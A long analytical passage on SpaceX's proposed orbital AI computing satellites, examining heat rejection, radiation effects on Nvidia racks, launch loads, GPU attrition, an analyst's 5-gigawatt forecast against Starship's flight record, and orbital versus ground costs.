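Radiator area grows in direct proportion to heat, so dividing the same computing among many satellites doesn't change the total area and makes each radiator much easier to fold up and launch. Forrester's *SpaceX's Million‑Satellite Ambition* argues that heat may be the real bottleneck, because radiators need an enormous area at power levels of several megawatts. A one-megawatt computer at 45 °C would indeed need nearly 1,000 square meters of two-sided panel, but SpaceX isn't proposing to put a computer that large on one satellite.

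The solar panels also need more area than the radiators. A square meter of AI1's solar panel produces 250 watts, while a square meter of two-sided radiator at 45 °C sheds over 1,000. The 175-kilowatt satellite therefore needs about 700 square meters of solar panel for its average load but only about a quarter as much radiator. If these satellites become too large, the solar panels will probably be the reason. Radiators could still be harder to keep light, because they have to hold pressurized liquid and survive punctures, whereas a solar panel with a small hole in it loses very little power.

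Musk told critics in March that it's "safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in ...". Tom's Hardware reports that he pointed to its more than 10,000 Starlink satellites. They are good evidence that SpaceX can build spacecraft in large numbers and keep their electronics at the right temperature, but weaker evidence that it can cool AI1, since none of them carries a computer that produces over 100 kilowatts of heat.

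SpaceX also says its satellites need about a tenth as much power for cooling as data centers on Earth, which use chillers, cooling towers and fans. The pumps use less than 2 percent of the rack's power, so a large saving over an older data center is believable. But Nvidia's 45 °C limit also reduces the need for chillers on the ground, because outside air is cooler than that almost everywhere. A new ground site built for Rubin racks would therefore already have much of the saving.

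SpaceX was more cautious with investors. Its prospectus, as Buntz quotes it, said the orbital computing program relied on "unproven technologies, or technologies that do not exist". The phrase covers the whole program, and companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of. Liquid loops and deployable radiators exist, but no one has yet flown them at this power with so little mass.

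If the radiators turn out to be too small, the computer might have to run its chips more slowly, but it wouldn't have to fail. GeekRadar points out that this could happen even if the satellite has plenty of electricity. With 110 square meters of panel at 45 °C, AI1 could sustain about 115 kilowatts, two-thirds of the 175-kilowatt average. Nvidia's rating of 3.6 exaflops for each satellite is a peak figure, and the company has not published a sustained one.

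## Radiation, launch loads and repair

A Starmind satellite's computer has to survive a rocket launch and then run for years in radiation that rarely reaches data centers on the ground. On Earth, technicians replace parts that break, but neither SpaceX nor Nvidia has announced a way to repair a rack in orbit.

### Upsets and accumulated dose

Most of the particles that get through a satellite's shielding are fast protons, and some are heavier nuclei from outside the solar system. A particle that passes through a chip knocks electrons loose along its path. If enough charge collects in one place, it causes a single-event upset, which flips a stored bit or changes the result of a calculation. The upset does no lasting damage, but if the flipped bit helps control the chip, the chip may hang until it is restarted. In rare cases, a particle opens an unintended path for current, which can burn out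 the chip unless the power is cut quickly.

Accumulated radiation dose damages chips over years. Passing particles leave charge trapped in the insulating layers around the transistors, and the transistors leak more current, slow down and eventually fail. Engineers measure dose in rads, and one rad is a hundredth of a joule of energy absorbed per kilogram of material.

Radiation affects the parts of the rack differently. An upset in a GPU's arithmetic circuits can corrupt a result without warning. The stacked memory beside each GPU stores extra bits for correcting small errors, but it may not be able to correct several flips in the same block. NVLink switches can detect damaged data and have it resent. An upset in a switch's control circuits is more serious, because every switch chip carries traffic for all 72 GPUs.

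Manufacturers make radiation-resistant chips, but *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for orbital AI because they are expensive, slower and several manufacturing generations behind. Orbital data centers therefore have to fly ordinary chips and rely on shielding and software.

### Google's proton-beam test

The best published evidence on radiation comes from Google's Project Suncatcher, a plan for AI satellites that would compete with Starmind. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of Trillium, a version of Google's TPU chip for AI, and its AMD host server. The researchers put the hardware in a beam of 67 MeV protons while it ran memory tests, heavy calculations and a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots. The beam was wide enough to cover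 the chip and its stacked memory.

They estimated that a chip in sun-synchronous orbit, behind the equivalent of 10 mm of aluminum, would absorb about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad in five years. The memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rad, almost three times that dose. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose any chip received. Accumulated dose therefore looks manageable for satellites with a five-year life.

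Upsets are more frequent. The last two columns of the table apply Google's results to a year in orbit, assuming that each Rubin GPU responds to radiation like a Trillium chip and each Vera CPU, with its memory, like Google's host server.

| Event | Average dose per event | Per chip or host per year | Per rack per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error in the AI chip | 17 rad | 8.8 | 635 |
| Memory error beyond repair | 44 rad | 3.4 | 245 |
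| Crash of the AI chip | 5,000 rad | 0.03 | 2 |
| Crash caused by the host's CPU | 450 rad | 0.33 | 12 |
| Crash caused by the host's memory | 400 rad | 0.38 | 14 |

At these rates, a rack would have a silent error every 14 hours and an unrepairable memory error every day and a half. If each memory error or crash stopped the whole rack for ten minutes, the rack would lose about 0.5 percent of its time.

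A Rubin rack would probably do worse. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of stacked memory, nine times as much as a Trillium chip. If memory errors rise in proportion, there would be one every four hours, and the lost time would be about 4 percent. Rubin's newer, 3-nanometer manufacturing process (SiliconANGLE, 2026) may not help. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that chips became less sensitive to upsets as transistors shrank, but this trend stops at the 5-nanometer generation.

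Google's test also left out some hazards. It used only protons, although heavy nuclei deposit far more charge and are more likely to burn out a chip, and it didn't include switch chips. Google estimated the dose for an altitude of about 650 km, close to the 600 km reported for AI1, but the FCC has authorized Starmind up to 1,002 km, where there are considerably more trapped protons. At 400 rad a year, memory like Trillium's would reach 2,000 rad in five years.

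### Do silent errors matter?

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that radiation would cause about one error in 3 million requests on a chip that handles one request per second. They consider this probably acceptable for inference, but say the effect on training needs more study. If all 72 GPUs in a rack spent a second on a single answer, the risk of an error would be about one in 50,000. In practice, a rack works on many requests at once, and an error may spoil only one of them.

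Philip Johnston, who runs the orbital data center startup Starcloud, is less worried about flipped bits. In *Greetings, Earthlings*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, he argues that most of them make no difference to quality, because a chatbot asked twice for a poem will write two different ones anyway. That is reasonable for poems but less convincing for an AI agent that writes code, where one wrong character can break a program. An error in a model's stored weights could also affect every answer until the software reloads them.

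Such errors can be hard to notice. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes a test of a much smaller AI chip running an image classifier. The chip gave wrong outputs even though the program kept running and the system log, power readings and a limited memory test all looked normal. An operator could catch lasting faults of this kind by regularly sending each satellite a question with a known answer, but this would miss an error that affects only one calculation.

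### The H100 in orbit

Starcloud-1, the 60-kilogram satellite that took an H100 into orbit in November 2025, carries five Nvidia GPUs in all. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that no fault in the H100 itself had required a restart. He was less satisfied with the power delivery and the solid-state drives.

The H100's record is good news, but one chip is limited evidence about a rack. Even if it had run nonstop for six months without a crash, the true rate could plausibly be as high as six crashes a year per GPU, or more than 400 a year for 72 GPUs. In fact, the H100 can work only in bursts, because Starcloud-1 absorbs heat in a material that melts as it warms. The satellite also didn't test NVLink switches, which a single H100 doesn't need.

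Johnston's concern about the drives fits earlier tests. According to *Learning in Orbit* (2026), the Aerospace Corporation, a US nonprofit research organization, tested four models of solid-state drive in a proton beam in 2022. The two Western Digital models froze a tenth as often as the other two, and one drive from another maker failed permanently. At an altitude of about 500 km, each drive of one Western Digital model would be expected to freeze about once every two years, and the host computer would have to be switched off and on each time. If an orbital rack had four drives in each of its 18 compute trays, it would have about 36 freezes a year with that model and about 360 with drives that froze ten times as often. The choice of drive could therefore matter more than a small improvement to the GPU.

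Nobody seems to have published a radiation test of a Blackwell or Rubin chip. Starcloud planned to fly a Blackwell on its second satellite in October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation*. But in Foust's *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites*, an interview published in May, Johnston said the launch was eight months away. Johnston also said that Starcloud had done three rounds of proton tests and one with heavy nuclei, which Google's test did not include. Starcloud has shared few of the results.

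SpaceX may soon be able to run radiation tests without outside help. Tech Newsday's *SpaceX builds particle accelerator to battle satellite-killing radiation* (2026) reports that the company is building a proton accelerator in Florida to test its spacecraft hardware.

### What Nvidia has disclosed about Kyber Galaxy

Nvidia calls Kyber Galaxy "space-qualified" and says its features include radiation tolerance, recovery from upsets and low-outgassing materials. "Space-qualified" normally means that hardware has passed tests for a particular mission, but Nvidia has not published the test levels, error rates, shielding mass or expected lifetime. SAE Media Group's *NVIDIA’s Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that "Thor is radiation approved", but Thor is a different chip, so his remark is not evidence about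 Rubin.

Shielding could add significant mass. Aluminum 10 mm thick weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, so wrapping it around a chassis 0.9 meters wide, 1.3 meters deep and 0.4 meters high would take about 110 kilograms, more than a fifth of the half ton that Buck gave for the whole system. The enclosure, cold plates and nearby parts of the satellite already provide some shielding, so the extra mass could be much smaller.

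The rack probably needs several methods to recover from upsets. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits, and software can regularly scan the memory to fix errors before a second one occurs in the same block. After a crash, the system can restart from a saved state. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Infrastructure in Space*, found that recovering work in progress was a serious problem when overheating interrupted an AI model on a satellite. A rack that crashes while answering thousands of requests has to recompute the text it was processing or load a saved copy.

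A stronger defense is lockstep processing, in which two chips do the same work and compare results. SiliconANGLE suggested that Nvidia's smaller Space-1 module might support it, because a picture of the module seemed to show two sets of chips. Running everything in lockstep would reduce the output of Kyber Galaxy's 72 GPUs to that of 36, so lockstep would make more sense for the few programs that control the satellite.

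Plastics, resins and glues can outgas, and the vapor can condense on laser optics, solar cells or radiators. If a rack contained 50 kilograms of these materials and a thousandth of that mass condensed nearby, the resulting 50 grams could cover 50 square meters with a film one micrometer thick. Replacing the NVLink cables with a thick board removes their plastic insulation but adds resin. Manufacturers can bake parts in a vacuum before launch to drive off much of the vapor.

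### Cables and a rigid board under vibration

A launch shakes the hardware hard for several minutes, which can crack solder joints, loosen cold plates and rub the plating off connectors. The Next Web reports that one of Starcloud-1's GPUs, an A6000, failed during launch, but the satellite carried only five GPUs, too few to give a useful failure rate.

Heavy trays make the problem worse. If the vibration peaked at ten times the force of gravity, an 18-kilogram compute tray would push on its supports with about 1,800 newtons, the weight of two large adults. The chassis has to hold each tray firmly enough to keep this force off the midplane connectors.

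Replacing cables with a midplane removes fewer failure points than one might expect, because the trays still have to plug into something:

| | Cable cartridges | Midplane |
|---|---|---|
| Signal contacts with the trays | 20,736 | 20,736 |
| Joints behind those contacts | Wire to connector | Connector pin to plated hole |
| Conductors between the joints | 10,368 wires that can rub or bend | 10,368 traces fixed inside the board |
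| Movement between trays | The cables can absorb some of it | The connectors take most of it |
| Repair on the ground | Replace one of four cartridges | Replace the whole board |

Both designs have the same number of contacts because both carry the same 5,184 pairs. Nothing between the midplane's contacts can move, but a large board can bend like a drumhead, so it needs a stiff frame.

Resin expands more than copper, so each change in temperature stretches or squeezes the copper lining of the plated holes. Repeated often enough, this can crack the copper. If the laminate expands through its thickness by 50 millionths per degree, against 17 for copper, a change of 40 degrees would create a mismatch of about 11 micrometers in a board 8.4 mm thick.

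The number of temperature cycles depends on whether SpaceX keeps the chips running in the Earth's shadow. At 600 km, AI1 would pass through the shadow about 1,300 times during its three-month shadow season, or nearly 7,000 times in five years. The board should stay warm if batteries power the chips through each pass, but it could cool and warm again each time if SpaceX pauses the chips to save on batteries.

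A passive midplane has no chips that radiation could upset or burn out, so it is one of the safer parts to use where repair is impossible. A single cracked hole would affect one of a GPU's 72 pairs, and the system might keep working if NVLink can run on fewer. But if the board carries power, a short circuit between its power layers could disable the whole rack.

### Five years without repair

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that technicians on the ground replace failed TPUs by hand, and that the simplest solution in space is to launch spare chips. Starcloud also plans to launch spares. Johnston expects no robotic repair for at least the company's first few generations of satellites, and he wants the satellites to last five to six years.

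The number of spares depends on how often GPUs fail. If 5 percent of working GPUs fail each year on the ground, and the rate in orbit is the same, the number left out of 72 after five years is:

72 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 56

The 5 percent is an assumption, so the table also gives results for a lower and a higher rate. The last column assumes that the operator uses 64 GPUs and keeps 8 as spares.

| GPUs that fail each year | Working after five years | Average over the five years | Time until the 8 spares run out |
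|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 65 | 68 | 5.8 years |
| 5% | 56 | 64 | 2.3 years |
| 10% | 43 | 56 | 1.1 years |

At a 5 percent annual failure rate, a fleet of 100 satellites would start with 7,200 working GPUs and have about 5,570 after five years. If GPUs failed independently, most satellites would then have between 49 and 63 working GPUs. Failures that disable a whole tray, such as a broken voltage converter, would remove four GPUs at once and widen that range.

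Radiation, vibration and hotter coolant could make the failure rate higher in orbit than on the ground. SpaceX can offset some of the increase by running each rack for a few weeks before launch, so that the weakest parts fail while technicians can still replace them.

Software can work around many GPU failures because NVLink switches connect every GPU to every other. If a model runs on groups of eight GPUs, any 56 working GPUs can form seven full groups, wherever they are in the rack. They would still have 16 terabytes of memory, many times what a model with two trillion four-bit weights needs to store them. Losing a switch chip would also be tolerable if the software can route around it. The rack has 36 of these chips, so each GPU would lose less than 3 percent of its NVLink bandwidth.

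Failed GPUs also matter less because the satellite's power is limited. With 56 of the 72 left, each could use 29 percent more power without raising the total, so computing output would fall by a smaller percentage than the number of GPUs. Johnston says the solar panels lose a few percent of their output a year. At 3 percent, the satellite would have 14 percent less power after five years, too little to run all 72 GPUs at their original speed even if none had failed.

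In *Orbital Data Centers*, Struhsaker (2026) argues for replacing the computer instead of the whole satellite. By his figures, the solar panels and radiators can last 25 years and make up at least 80 percent of the satellite's mass, while the computing hardware lasts about five years. Over 25 years, launching one complete satellite and four replacement computers would then require lifting the mass of 1.8 satellites instead of five, which matches his estimate of a 64 percent saving.

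Struhsaker has in mind satellites above 700 km, where little air slows them. AI1 would fly lower and has very large panels, so it would need more propellant to stay up for 25 years. A servicing craft would also have to dock with it and connect coolant pipes and heavy power contacts without a leak. SpaceX has not announced a servicing port for AI1.

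## The forecast of 10,000 racks and 5 GW by 2028

On 10 November 2026, Jeff Pu of GF Securities forecast that SpaceX could have 5 gigawatts of AI computing in orbit by 2028, from about 10,000 Kessel racks. His power figures for the racks add up to much less than that. The launch rate he assumes would carry only about a fifth of it, even if SpaceX kept up that rate until the end of 2028.

According to EconoTimes, Pu expects suppliers to raise output from the second half of 2027 into 2028. He also assumes that SpaceX will have four working Starship launch pads by the end of 2027 and will launch twice a week in the second half of that year. SpaceX has not committed to either.

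### The missing gigawatts

Pu's power figures for each rack are already well above other estimates, but the total still falls short:

10,000 × 280 kW = 2.8 GW on average

10,000 × 350 to 400 kW = 3.5 to 4 GW at peak

5 GW ÷ 10,000 = 500 kW per rack

EconoTimes calls the forecast "unreconciled" with these figures, and Pu does not seem to have explained the difference in public.

If he counted the power of the whole satellite, most of the extra would be spare solar capacity. To keep a 280-kilowatt rack running through the satellite's longest periods in the Earth's shadow, the array would need to produce about 354 kilowatts in sunlight. To still produce that much after losing 3 percent a year for five years, it would have to start at about 410 kilowatts, which is well short of the forecast's 500 kilowatts per rack.

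Pu may also have counted power as developers on the ground often do, by including cooling and electrical losses for the entire site. Adding 25 percent for this overhead to his highest peak figure gives exactly 500 kilowatts. However, SpaceX argues for orbit partly because most of this overhead disappears there.

More racks would also close the gap. Reaching 5 gigawatts would take about 17,900 racks at 280 kilowatts each, or 12,500 to 14,300 at his peak figures. Nobody would normally round any of these to 10,000. Perhaps the 5 gigawatts includes racks for data centers on the ground, since an analyst who follows suppliers might see only the combined order.

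Ten thousand racks would draw 1.75 gigawatts at the more likely average of 175 kilowatts each, or 1.2 gigawatts at the 120 kilowatts of SpaceX's June design. The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit* (2026) gives a similar scale based on Google's Suncatcher research, which implies that matching a one-gigawatt data center would take roughly 10,000 satellites. Pu's forecast of 10,000 racks is therefore easier to defend than his forecast of 5 gigawatts.

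### The unverified order for 6,000 racks

FUNDA, the newsletter that reported the order, gives smaller figures. It says SpaceX has ordered 6,000 racks for 2027, which would total 1.05 gigawatts in orbit at its assumed average of 175 kilowatts each. FUNDA considers it optimistic to expect about 1 gigawatt, nearly all of that order, to be operating in orbit by the end of 2028.

EconoTimes' *SpaceX Orders 6,000 Racks for Orbital Data Center in 2027* (2026) overstated the evidence on 8 November by repeating the order as fact without naming a source. Three days later, the same outlet attributed the claim to FUNDA and described it as unverified, which is the more reliable account.

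FUNDA expects the manufacturer to finish new-product introduction, the move from prototypes to regular production, in May 2027 and to end production in December. That leaves about seven months to build 6,000 racks, or nearly 200 a week. The factory would also need 6,000 good midplanes, and this type of board may have a low yield.

Some or all of these racks could be meant for data centers on the ground. SpaceX needs tens of thousands of racks there for its 2027 construction program, so an order for 6,000 Kessel racks would not be unusual. FUNDA assigns them to orbit, but a supplier may not know where its customer will install a rack, especially if the ground and space versions share most of their parts.

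### How many flights 10,000 satellites need

Two launches a week from July 2027 to December 2028 would make about 156 flights. Pu's assumption covers only the first six months, so this extends it by a year. If every flight carried nothing but Starmind satellites, with one rack in each, then:

10,000 satellites ÷ 156 flights ≈ 64 satellites per flight

100 tons ÷ 64 satellites ≈ 1.6 tons per satellite

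The 100 metric tons is roughly the payload SpaceX designed the current Starship to carry to low orbit while reusing both stages. The satellites would probably be heavier than 1.6 tons. The table uses SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton for AI1. The lower mass in each row is based on average power and the higher one on peak power.

| Power figures | Mass of one satellite | Satellites per 100-ton flight | Flights for 10,000 satellites |
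|---|---|---|---|
| June design: 120 kW average, 150 kW peak | 1.7–2.1 tons | 46–58 | 170–220 |
| August figures: 175 kW average, 250 kW peak | 2.5–3.6 tons | 28–40 | 250–360 |
| Pu's rack: 280 kW average, 350–400 kW peak | 4.0–5.7 tons | 17–25 | 400–590 |

Even the lightest version needs more than 156 flights, and Pu's version needs at least two and a half times as many. To fit 64 of his satellites on each flight, SpaceX would have only about a ton per satellite for everything except the half-ton computer. Each satellite needs roughly 1,400 square meters of solar panel and radiator for its 280 kilowatts. Even if the whole ton went to the panels and radiators, they would have to weigh less than 0.8 kilograms per square meter, about the same as ten layers of office paper, and nothing would be left for the frame, batteries or thrusters.

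The number of satellites isn't really what matters here. At a fixed ratio of power to mass, the total launch mass depends only on the total power, however SpaceX divides it up:

| Power in orbit | Mass at 70 kW per ton | Flights of 100 tons | Flights per week, July 2027 to December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 14,300 tons | 143 | 1.8 |
| 2.8 GW | 40,000 tons | 400 | 5.1 |
| 5 GW | 71,400 tons | 714 | 9.2 |

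The 156 flights would carry about 1.1 gigawatts, so Pu's launch assumption supports FUNDA's optimistic case much better than it does his own forecast. Reaching 5 gigawatts would require either more than nine Starship flights a week or satellites that produce over four times as much power per ton as SpaceX advertises.

Several things would push the total below 1.1 gigawatts. Musk's target for the first Starmind launch is the fourth quarter of 2027, so flights from July to September of that year would carry something else, which leaves about 130 flights. SpaceX also wants Starship for its Starlink satellites and for NASA's Moon program. Satellites usually need weeks or months to climb from the orbit where the rocket releases them, so those launched at the very end of 2028 would not be working before 2029.

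The orbit also reduces the payload Starship can carry. A rocket flying east from Texas gains about 0.4 kilometers per second from the Earth's rotation. A sun-synchronous orbit runs nearly over the poles and slightly westward, so Starship would lose that gain and need about half a kilometer per second more than on an eastward launch. For an upper stage that weighs 150 tons empty and burns 1,600 tons of propellant, this would cut the payload from 100 tons to roughly 65. These weights are approximate, but at 65 tons per flight, 130 flights would carry only about 0.6 gigawatts.

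The growth Pu forecasts could come later than 2028. SpaceX might launch four times a week in 2028, make the satellites lighter, or introduce the larger Starship it has proposed, which would lift about 200 tons. With four 200-ton flights a week throughout 2028, it could launch nearly 3 gigawatts that year. But each of these improvements would have to arrive on time, and Starship has only just begun to reach orbit.

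### Starship's record so far

The current version of Starship, V3, first flew on 22 May 2026 (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX will launch Starship, the world's largest rocket, on critical Flight 13*). It has flown four times, and a fifth flight is due in mid-December.

| Flight | Date in 2026 | Result | Days since the previous flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22 May | First V3 test | – |
| 13 | 24 July | Suborbital; released Starlink satellites | 63 |
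| 14 | 28 September | First orbital flight, shorter than planned | 66 |
| 15 | 13 November | Completed 14 orbits; SpaceX caught the upper stage but lost the booster | 46 |
| 16 | 16 December at the earliest | Planned, with 26 Starlink satellites | 33 |

Each flight since May has gone further than the one before. On Flight 13, the upper stage released its satellites and came down in one piece, although some of the booster's engines failed to relight for its landing in the sea (Boyle, 2026, *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact*). Flight 14 reached orbit despite losing one of 33 booster engines and one of six upper-stage engines (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*). Starship can therefore lose an engine on each stage and still deliver its cargo, which is useful for a rocket that has to fly often.

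Flight 15 was the most important Starship flight for Starmind. Inquisitr's *SpaceX catches Starship from space for the first time* (2026) reports that the launch tower's mechanical arms caught the upper stage when it returned after about 22 hours in space, but the booster had exploded over the Gulf of Mexico soon after launch. SpaceX has caught boosters on earlier flights, but it has not yet recovered both stages from the same flight or flown an upper stage twice.

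Each Starship has 39 engines, so without reuse, two flights a week would use up two complete rockets, including 78 engines, every week. Lausson (2026) reports in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant* that both of Flight 16's stages are new, so the flight will not test reuse of the recovered stage.

The 33 days between Flights 15 and 16 would be Starship's shortest gap yet, according to Lausson (2026), *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*. Pu's rate allows three and a half days between flights. Three gaps are too few to establish a trend, but if every gap were 30 percent shorter than the last, roughly as they have been recently, SpaceX would be launching about twice a week by the end of February 2027. Hardly anyone expects that. A test program can speed up quickly at first because engineers have fewer problems to fix between flights, but later it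 runs into limits such as pad repairs, propellant deliveries and the number of rockets available.

SpaceX first landed a booster from its smaller Falcon rockets in December 2015, and first made more than 100 Falcon launches in a year in 2024. In Pu's scenario, Starship reaches a similar rate less than a year after its first upper-stage catch. SpaceX has far more experience now, and a fully reusable Starship wouldn't need a new upper stage for each flight as Falcon does. Those are good reasons to expect Starship launches to increase faster than Falcon launches did, though perhaps not eight times faster.

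With four pads, each would need to launch only once every two weeks to reach Pu's rate of two launches a week. But he expects the fourth pad by the end of 2027, and the twice-weekly launches would begin in July, so fewer pads would have to handle them at first. Every Starship so far has launched from Texas. Flight 16 was supposed to be the first from Florida, but Lausson reported on 1 December that this might have to wait until February. SpaceX announced a Louisiana spaceport in August, but Buntz gives 2029 as the earliest date for its first launch, which is too late for the 2028 forecast.

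The payload Pu needs is also unproven. Flights 14 and 15 each carried 26 Starlink V3 satellites, and 林 (2026), in *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場*, gives the same number for Flight 16. Each satellite weighs an estimated two tons, so 26 would weigh about 50 tons, half the payload in the calculations above. SpaceX may be leaving a margin on test flights. If it launched Starmind satellites 26 at a time, 156 flights would put 4,056 of them in orbit, or about 0.7 gigawatts at 175 kilowatts each.

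### Chips, satellites and a license

On 25 November, the US government authorized SpaceX to launch up to 1 million satellites, according to AFP's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). Pu's 10,000 satellites would be 1 percent of that number.

SpaceX has more work to do on manufacturing. It is building the Gigasat Factory in Bastrop, Texas, which it says should allow production of thousands of AI satellites "starting as soon as late 2027". To complete 10,000 between October 2027 and the end of 2028, the factory would have to average about 22 satellites a day, each with a tested 72-GPU computer and hundreds of square meters of folded panels. A new factory normally takes months to approach its full rate, so daily output in late 2028 would have to be much higher.

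The racks might arrive faster than SpaceX could launch them. In FUNDA's schedule, the manufacturer finishes all 6,000 by December 2027. At 40 satellites per flight and two flights a week from October, SpaceX could have launched only about 1,000 by then. The other roughly 5,000 racks would be in storage, losing value as Nvidia brought out newer chips. Ordering so early would make sense mainly if SpaceX needed to secure scarce parts or could install the waiting racks on the ground.

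Chip supply is another constraint. Pu's forecast requires 720,000 Rubin GPUs, and FUNDA's order requires 432,000. Tom's Hardware reports that SpaceX has acknowledged needing many more chips for orbital computing than it can currently get. According to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*, Musk expects SpaceX to receive a "very significant percentage" of Nvidia's GPU output in 2027, but SpaceX's data centers on the ground would compete for the same chips.

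The ground program also weakens the reason for hurrying into orbit. Musk aims to have 20 gigawatts of power and cooling on the ground by the end of 2027, deliberately more than the available GPUs can use, so that SpaceX can install chips as they arrive. If SpaceX succeeds, it will be short of chips rather than electricity, and each rack it sends to orbit will leave powered space on the ground unused. Orbit would add computing capacity only if the ground sites fell behind. They may well do so, since Knuhtsen and colleagues find that SpaceX controls over 8 gigawatts of power, while its data centers would need more than 9. Even then, orbit would help only if the shortage lasted until Starmind satellites were launching in large numbers.

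### What SpaceX and Nvidia have promised

In June, SpaceX said it wanted to be launching orbital computing capacity at a rate of 1 gigawatt a year by the end of 2027. Musk advised taking the figure with a "grain of salt," according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes news. If SpaceX reached that rate on schedule and held it throughout 2028, it would have about 1 gigawatt in orbit at the end of that year, the same as FUNDA's optimistic case. To reach Pu's 5 gigawatts by then, it would have to average about five times that rate throughout 2028.

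In August, Musk promised "significant scale" in 2028 without giving a number of satellites or gigawatts. A few hundred satellites would be significant scale for a new kind of spacecraft, but 300 of them would together average only about 0.05 gigawatts. Nvidia's December announcement adds only the year of the first launch, 2027.

SpaceX was more cautious in the prospectus it filed in May. It expected to deploy the first satellites "as early as 2028" and, according to MEXC, to earn revenue from them by the end of the decade. It described the technology as unproven and warned investors that the required launch rate might be difficult or impossible to determine. SpaceX had not yet announced its partnership with Nvidia, so the newer target may reflect real progress, but the company has not withdrawn its warning about launches.

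Musk's long-term predictions go far beyond 5 gigawatts. Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026), in *to boldly go the case for space datacenters*, quote him saying in February that SpaceX would launch "a few hundred gigawatts per year" of AI computing within about five years. Buntz reports that he also spoke of preparing for 10,000 to 30,000 launches a year. At 100 tons per launch and 70 kilowatts per ton, that many launches would carry 70 to 210 gigawatts a year. His two predictions are therefore roughly consistent, which suggests that the ratios used here are close to SpaceX's own. Pu's 714 flights would be a small fraction of the launches Musk described, but more than 140 times the five flights Starship will have made in 2026 if Flight 16 leaves on time.

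### Compared with the ground

SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of capacity on the ground at the end of September 2026. That is a nameplate figure, the maximum that the installed equipment can use, so it is most fairly compared with peak power in orbit. Pu's 10,000 racks, at 3.5 to 4 gigawatts, would have more than twice the ground capacity. FUNDA's 6,000 racks, at a peak of 250 kilowatts each, would total 1.5 gigawatts, slightly less than the capacity on the ground.

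In the year to September, SpaceX added 1.1 gigawatts on the ground, where trucks can deliver racks and technicians can repair them. FUNDA's optimistic case would require a similar increase in orbit within about 15 months of the first launch.

A much smaller total seems more likely. If Starship flies 100 times in 2028, twenty times its likely total for 2026, and half of those flights carry 40 Starmind satellites each, SpaceX will have launched 2,000 satellites with a combined average power of 0.35 gigawatts. That would be a major achievement, since no Starmind satellite has launched yet, but it would be less than 3 percent of the 13 gigawatts that SpaceX hopes to have on the ground a year earlier.

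## What a rack in orbit costs against one on the ground

At today's launch prices, a Rubin rack in orbit would cost about 40 percent more over five years than the same rack on the ground, even with a very cheap satellite. The costs would be equal at a launch price of roughly $210 per kilogram. The computer makes up over three-quarters of the ground total and costs about the same in both places, so even with free launches, the rack in orbit would be only about 7 percent cheaper than the one on the ground.

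### The bill on the ground

Morgan Stanley estimates that the parts of one Vera Rubin NVL72 cost $7,803,148, including $2,001,600 for memory, according to PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*. Tom's Hardware reports prices of up to $8.8 million for a complete rack. The comparison below uses $7.8 million.

On the ground, the rack also needs a share of a building. *To Boldly Go*, SemiAnalysis's study of orbital data centers, estimates that a grid-connected data center costs $12 to $15 million per megawatt and lasts 15 years. At $15 million per megawatt, 200 kilowatts of capacity costs $3 million, so five years of use costs $1 million.

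The rack draws 175 kilowatts on average and uses about 7.7 million kilowatt-hours in five years. That electricity costs $0.67 million at the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that Nishball and colleagues assume. They add 35 percent, or $0.23 million, for cooling and electrical losses, which is probably an overestimate for a rack that accepts warm coolant.

Staff, maintenance and taxes cost between $0.25 million and $0.4 million, based on the figures Kees van Berkel's *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* gives for a one-gigawatt site. With the higher figure, the ground total is $10.1 million.

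### The bill in orbit

The launch bill follows from a simple formula:

launch cost = satellite mass × price per kilogram

For a 175-kilowatt satellite, 3 tons is near the middle of the mass range that SpaceX's power-to-mass ratio implies. Michigan Public (2026) gives an estimate of about $1,000 per kilogram for today's launch price, while Nishball and colleagues estimate $1,400 to $1,800 for Falcon 9. Nishball and colleagues also say SpaceX envisions about $250 per kilogram for Starship.

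3,000 kg × $1,500 = $4.5 million

3,000 kg × $250 = $0.75 million

The price could fall further if SpaceX reuses both stages many times. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by a research organization, assumes that a Starship booster costs $60 million and an upper stage $30 million. If each flies ten times, with $5 million of other costs per flight and a payload of 150 tons:

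($6 million + $3 million + $5 million) ÷ 150,000 kg ≈ $93 per kg

Forethought estimates $51 per kilogram if each vehicle flies 25 times and operations are cheaper. If SpaceX reuses only the booster, the figure is $228. Payload affects the cost per kilogram just as much. The current Starship could probably carry only about 65 tons to a sun-synchronous orbit, so the $14 million flight would cost $215 per kilogram. These are possible costs to SpaceX, and an outside customer would also pay SpaceX's profit margin.

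The price of the satellite is harder to estimate. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a 30.5-kilowatt satellite costs about $1.5 million in 2026, excluding its computer and launch. Scaled to 175 kilowatts, that is $8.6 million. Forethought is far more optimistic about mass production. In its middle scenario, the satellite and launch together cost about $1.2 million per 175 kilowatts, excluding its allowance for failed chips. This comparison assumes $1 million for the satellite alone, which is its guess most favorable to orbit. Flight operations add perhaps $0.1 million if SpaceX can spread their cost over a large fleet.

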